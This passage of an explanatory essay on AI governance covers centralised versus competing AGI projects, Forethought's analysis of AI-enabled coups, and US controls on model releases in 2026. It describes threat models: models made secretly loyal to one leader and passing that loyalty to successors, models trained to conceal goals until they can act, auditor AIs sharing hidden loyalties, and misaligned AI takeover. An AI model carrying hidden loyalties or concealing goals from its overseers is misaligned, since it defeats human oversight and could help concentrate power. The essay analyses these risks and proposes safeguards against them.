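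*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. In "The Plateau", developers run short of good data and cheap models spread widely. MIRI's map leaves out this scenario because it assumes that superintelligence is coming. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them. Barnett and Scher expect governments to take more control as AI gains military importance. Events in 2026 fit their expectation better, since the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models.

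MIRI's map has no separate place for state licensing or a joint international project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should build AGI together, and its *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. In an interview published by Forethought, the researcher Rose Hadshar discussed using Intelsat as a model. Governments set up this consortium in 1964 to run communications satellites, and gave members votes in proportion to their investment. The United States began with more than half of the votes. A similar AGI project might be acceptable to Washington while giving its allies a share. If China stayed out, though, the most dangerous race would continue.

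### Building AI and controlling its use

Development is centralised if one project trains the most capable systems. Deployment is centralised if one project or authority controls them once they exist. One can happen without the other:

| | Many organisations control access | One authority controls access |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | A project that has to supply competing sellers | A secret military project |
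| Several developers | An open market | Companies that need one regulator's approval |

Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest two mixed arrangements in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project could do only the main training and the safety tests, then give private companies models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models and sell access to them. Alternatively, several projects could compete, but each would need permission from a single body to train a significantly more capable model. The AI 2040 plan also keeps several developers, under a ceiling that two governments set together.

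Competing developers can also depend on one supplier, as they do on TSMC for chips. But cutting off supplies gives the supplier only crude control, because it can't decide how developers use the chips they already have. A regulator can act faster and more precisely, provided it knows which models exist.

### The case for one project

A single Western project would not have to race Western competitors to release. It could also pause with one decision, whereas separate companies each have to trust that the others will stop. Hadshar and Davidson accept that merging would probably reduce racing between companies, but they doubt it would do so by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. A merger would also end any competition between companies to look safer than their rivals.

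Security is another reason to merge. One project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them with and closer help from the government. But it would also attract more determined spies, and a very large project might have as many staff and buildings to protect as the companies it replaced. The government could instead require strong security at several companies and help them achieve it.

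Merging would also pool computing power, which could lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for a pause. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, 3.6 times as many as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown fourfold a year, so the merger would bring a one-time gain equal to slightly less than a year of that growth, and bureaucracy could offset some of it.

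### The case against one project

China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. The American lead might then not grow. Pausing would also be politically difficult, even with a comfortable lead, if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China.

A single project also means one mistake can affect everyone who uses its AI. Whether more projects would be safer depends on whether other developers could contain the damage from one failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI. With five projects, the chance that at least one loses control is 23%. One project is much safer than five if a single such AI is enough for a catastrophe, but five may be safer if the other four could contain it with their own AI. Containment is more likely to succeed if progress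 is continuous and developers have similar capabilities than if one suddenly jumps ahead.

Hadshar and Davidson consider concentration of power the most important objection to a single project. Such a project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its abuses. It would have less reason to sell its best AI. It would also be closer to the government, since several companies would have to share the president's attention. Designers could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but the project could abandon those rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

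Hadshar and Davidson think that centralising would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. They think so partly because they put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI below 10%. To see why this estimate matters, suppose that a merger would remove a fifth of the takeover risk but add four percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 10%, the merger removes two percentage points of risk and adds four. At 20% the two effects cancel out, and above 20% the merger reduces the total risk.

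But even if the risk of takeover is high, merging into one project is safer only if its leaders would use their control to slow down. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome and still reject a national project, because they expect it to race.

Hadshar and Davidson reject the argument that centralisation is inevitable and that the sensible course is therefore to design a good version early. Rising costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns $100 billion in total and costs each developer $40 billion, two developers can split the revenue and both profit. Governments can also get what they need through contracts, without owning the developer. To stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead, a law could make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.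 If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that rule would keep rivals about a year behind at most. During an intelligence explosion the delay would be shorter, but even a tenfold gap in effective compute might be dangerous.

### How AI could make a coup easier

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the protection such refusals provide. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders. If AI did those jobs and obeyed one leader, people could no longer stop that leader by refusing to cooperate.

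Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 20 go along is only about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will probably all obey or all refuse, so whoever trains the model makes the decision that many officers used to make. AI trained to refuse reliably could protect a democracy better than people do, but AI trained to obey the president would offer no protection.

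The head of an AI company, like a president, could plot to seize power. He could tell AI systems that do research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which might eventually run military robots. This would be hard to hide today because many people work on each model, but it becomes easier once AI does the research. Researchers have already trained models to conceal a goal until they can act on it, though auditors can still detect such crude deception.

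A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could also seize power. Its members might use the AI to hack military systems, design new weapons or plan how to weaken courts and win elections. They would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

A single project makes all this easier. Nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and the project's own AI auditors might share those loyalties. The armed forces would also depend on one supplier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the risk remains serious with several companies, since a chief executive or a head of state could still abuse a strong position. All their scenarios require AI far more capable than 2025's, and some also require armies to replace soldiers with robots.

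### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and his co-authors propose different safeguards for different routes to power:

| Route to power | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| A leader orders AI soldiers to stage a coup | Train them to refuse illegal orders; divide command so that nobody controls enough of them |
| A developer hides a loyalty in military AI | Let independent auditors inspect models, code and training data; buy military AI from several developers |
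| Plotters hack military AI | Use the best hacking AI to secure armed forces, governments and laboratories first; fit weapons with simple off switches |
| A company or official builds weapons in secret | Put AI weapons research under both the executive and the legislature |
| An elected leader uses better AI to weaken opponents | Give all major parties access to AI for strategy; ban partisan use of government AI |

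AI companies would need general protections as well. Different teams should handle different stages of development, and security should hold even against senior executives. Companies should take a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that anyone can later check whether somebody has altered it. They should also tell employees, auditors and legislators what their unreleased models can do, and protect whistleblowers.

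If a government creates a single project, Davidson and his co-authors want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it. They also want several companies to sell access to its models. An obvious objection is that a leader who wants to seize power could cancel many of these protections. They reply that other powerful people would resist, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy. It is therefore important to have the safeguards in place before an easy opportunity arises.

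### What the US government controlled in late 2026

The American government entered 2026 with little say over the release of AI models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that directed agencies to develop secret tests of AI's hacking ability and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

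Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known such use of export controls. By Anthropic's account, officials feared that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The company thought the problem was narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation.

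OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration cleared it for general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, despite the order's wording. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approval process "almost vibes-based". The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it, and the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

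The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, but the Accord set no dates. In December they agreed to these deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

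| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say when its technical safety controls will be ready |
| 31 January 2027 | Meet minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to have independent board members review its compliance |

The promises are voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every other deadline before anyone had audited a model. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding.

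None of this centralises development. The companies still compete, choose what to train and decide how to use their chips. But the government has gained something close to a veto over the release of leading American models, which partly centralises deployment. The government can also disrupt a company's internal work, as it did when the June ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But the order does not oblige a company to disclose a model it uses only for its own research, where an intelligence explosion would probably start. The veto also doesn't cover Chinese open-weight models.

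The government's power over releases is also legally uncertain. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability. This discretion lets officials act quickly against a dangerous model, but also favour their friends. In a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, the administration secretly grants early access to the Republican National Committee and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. That would be a small version of the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. The Center wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would keep most of the government's power to stop a dangerous release and make that power much harder to abuse.
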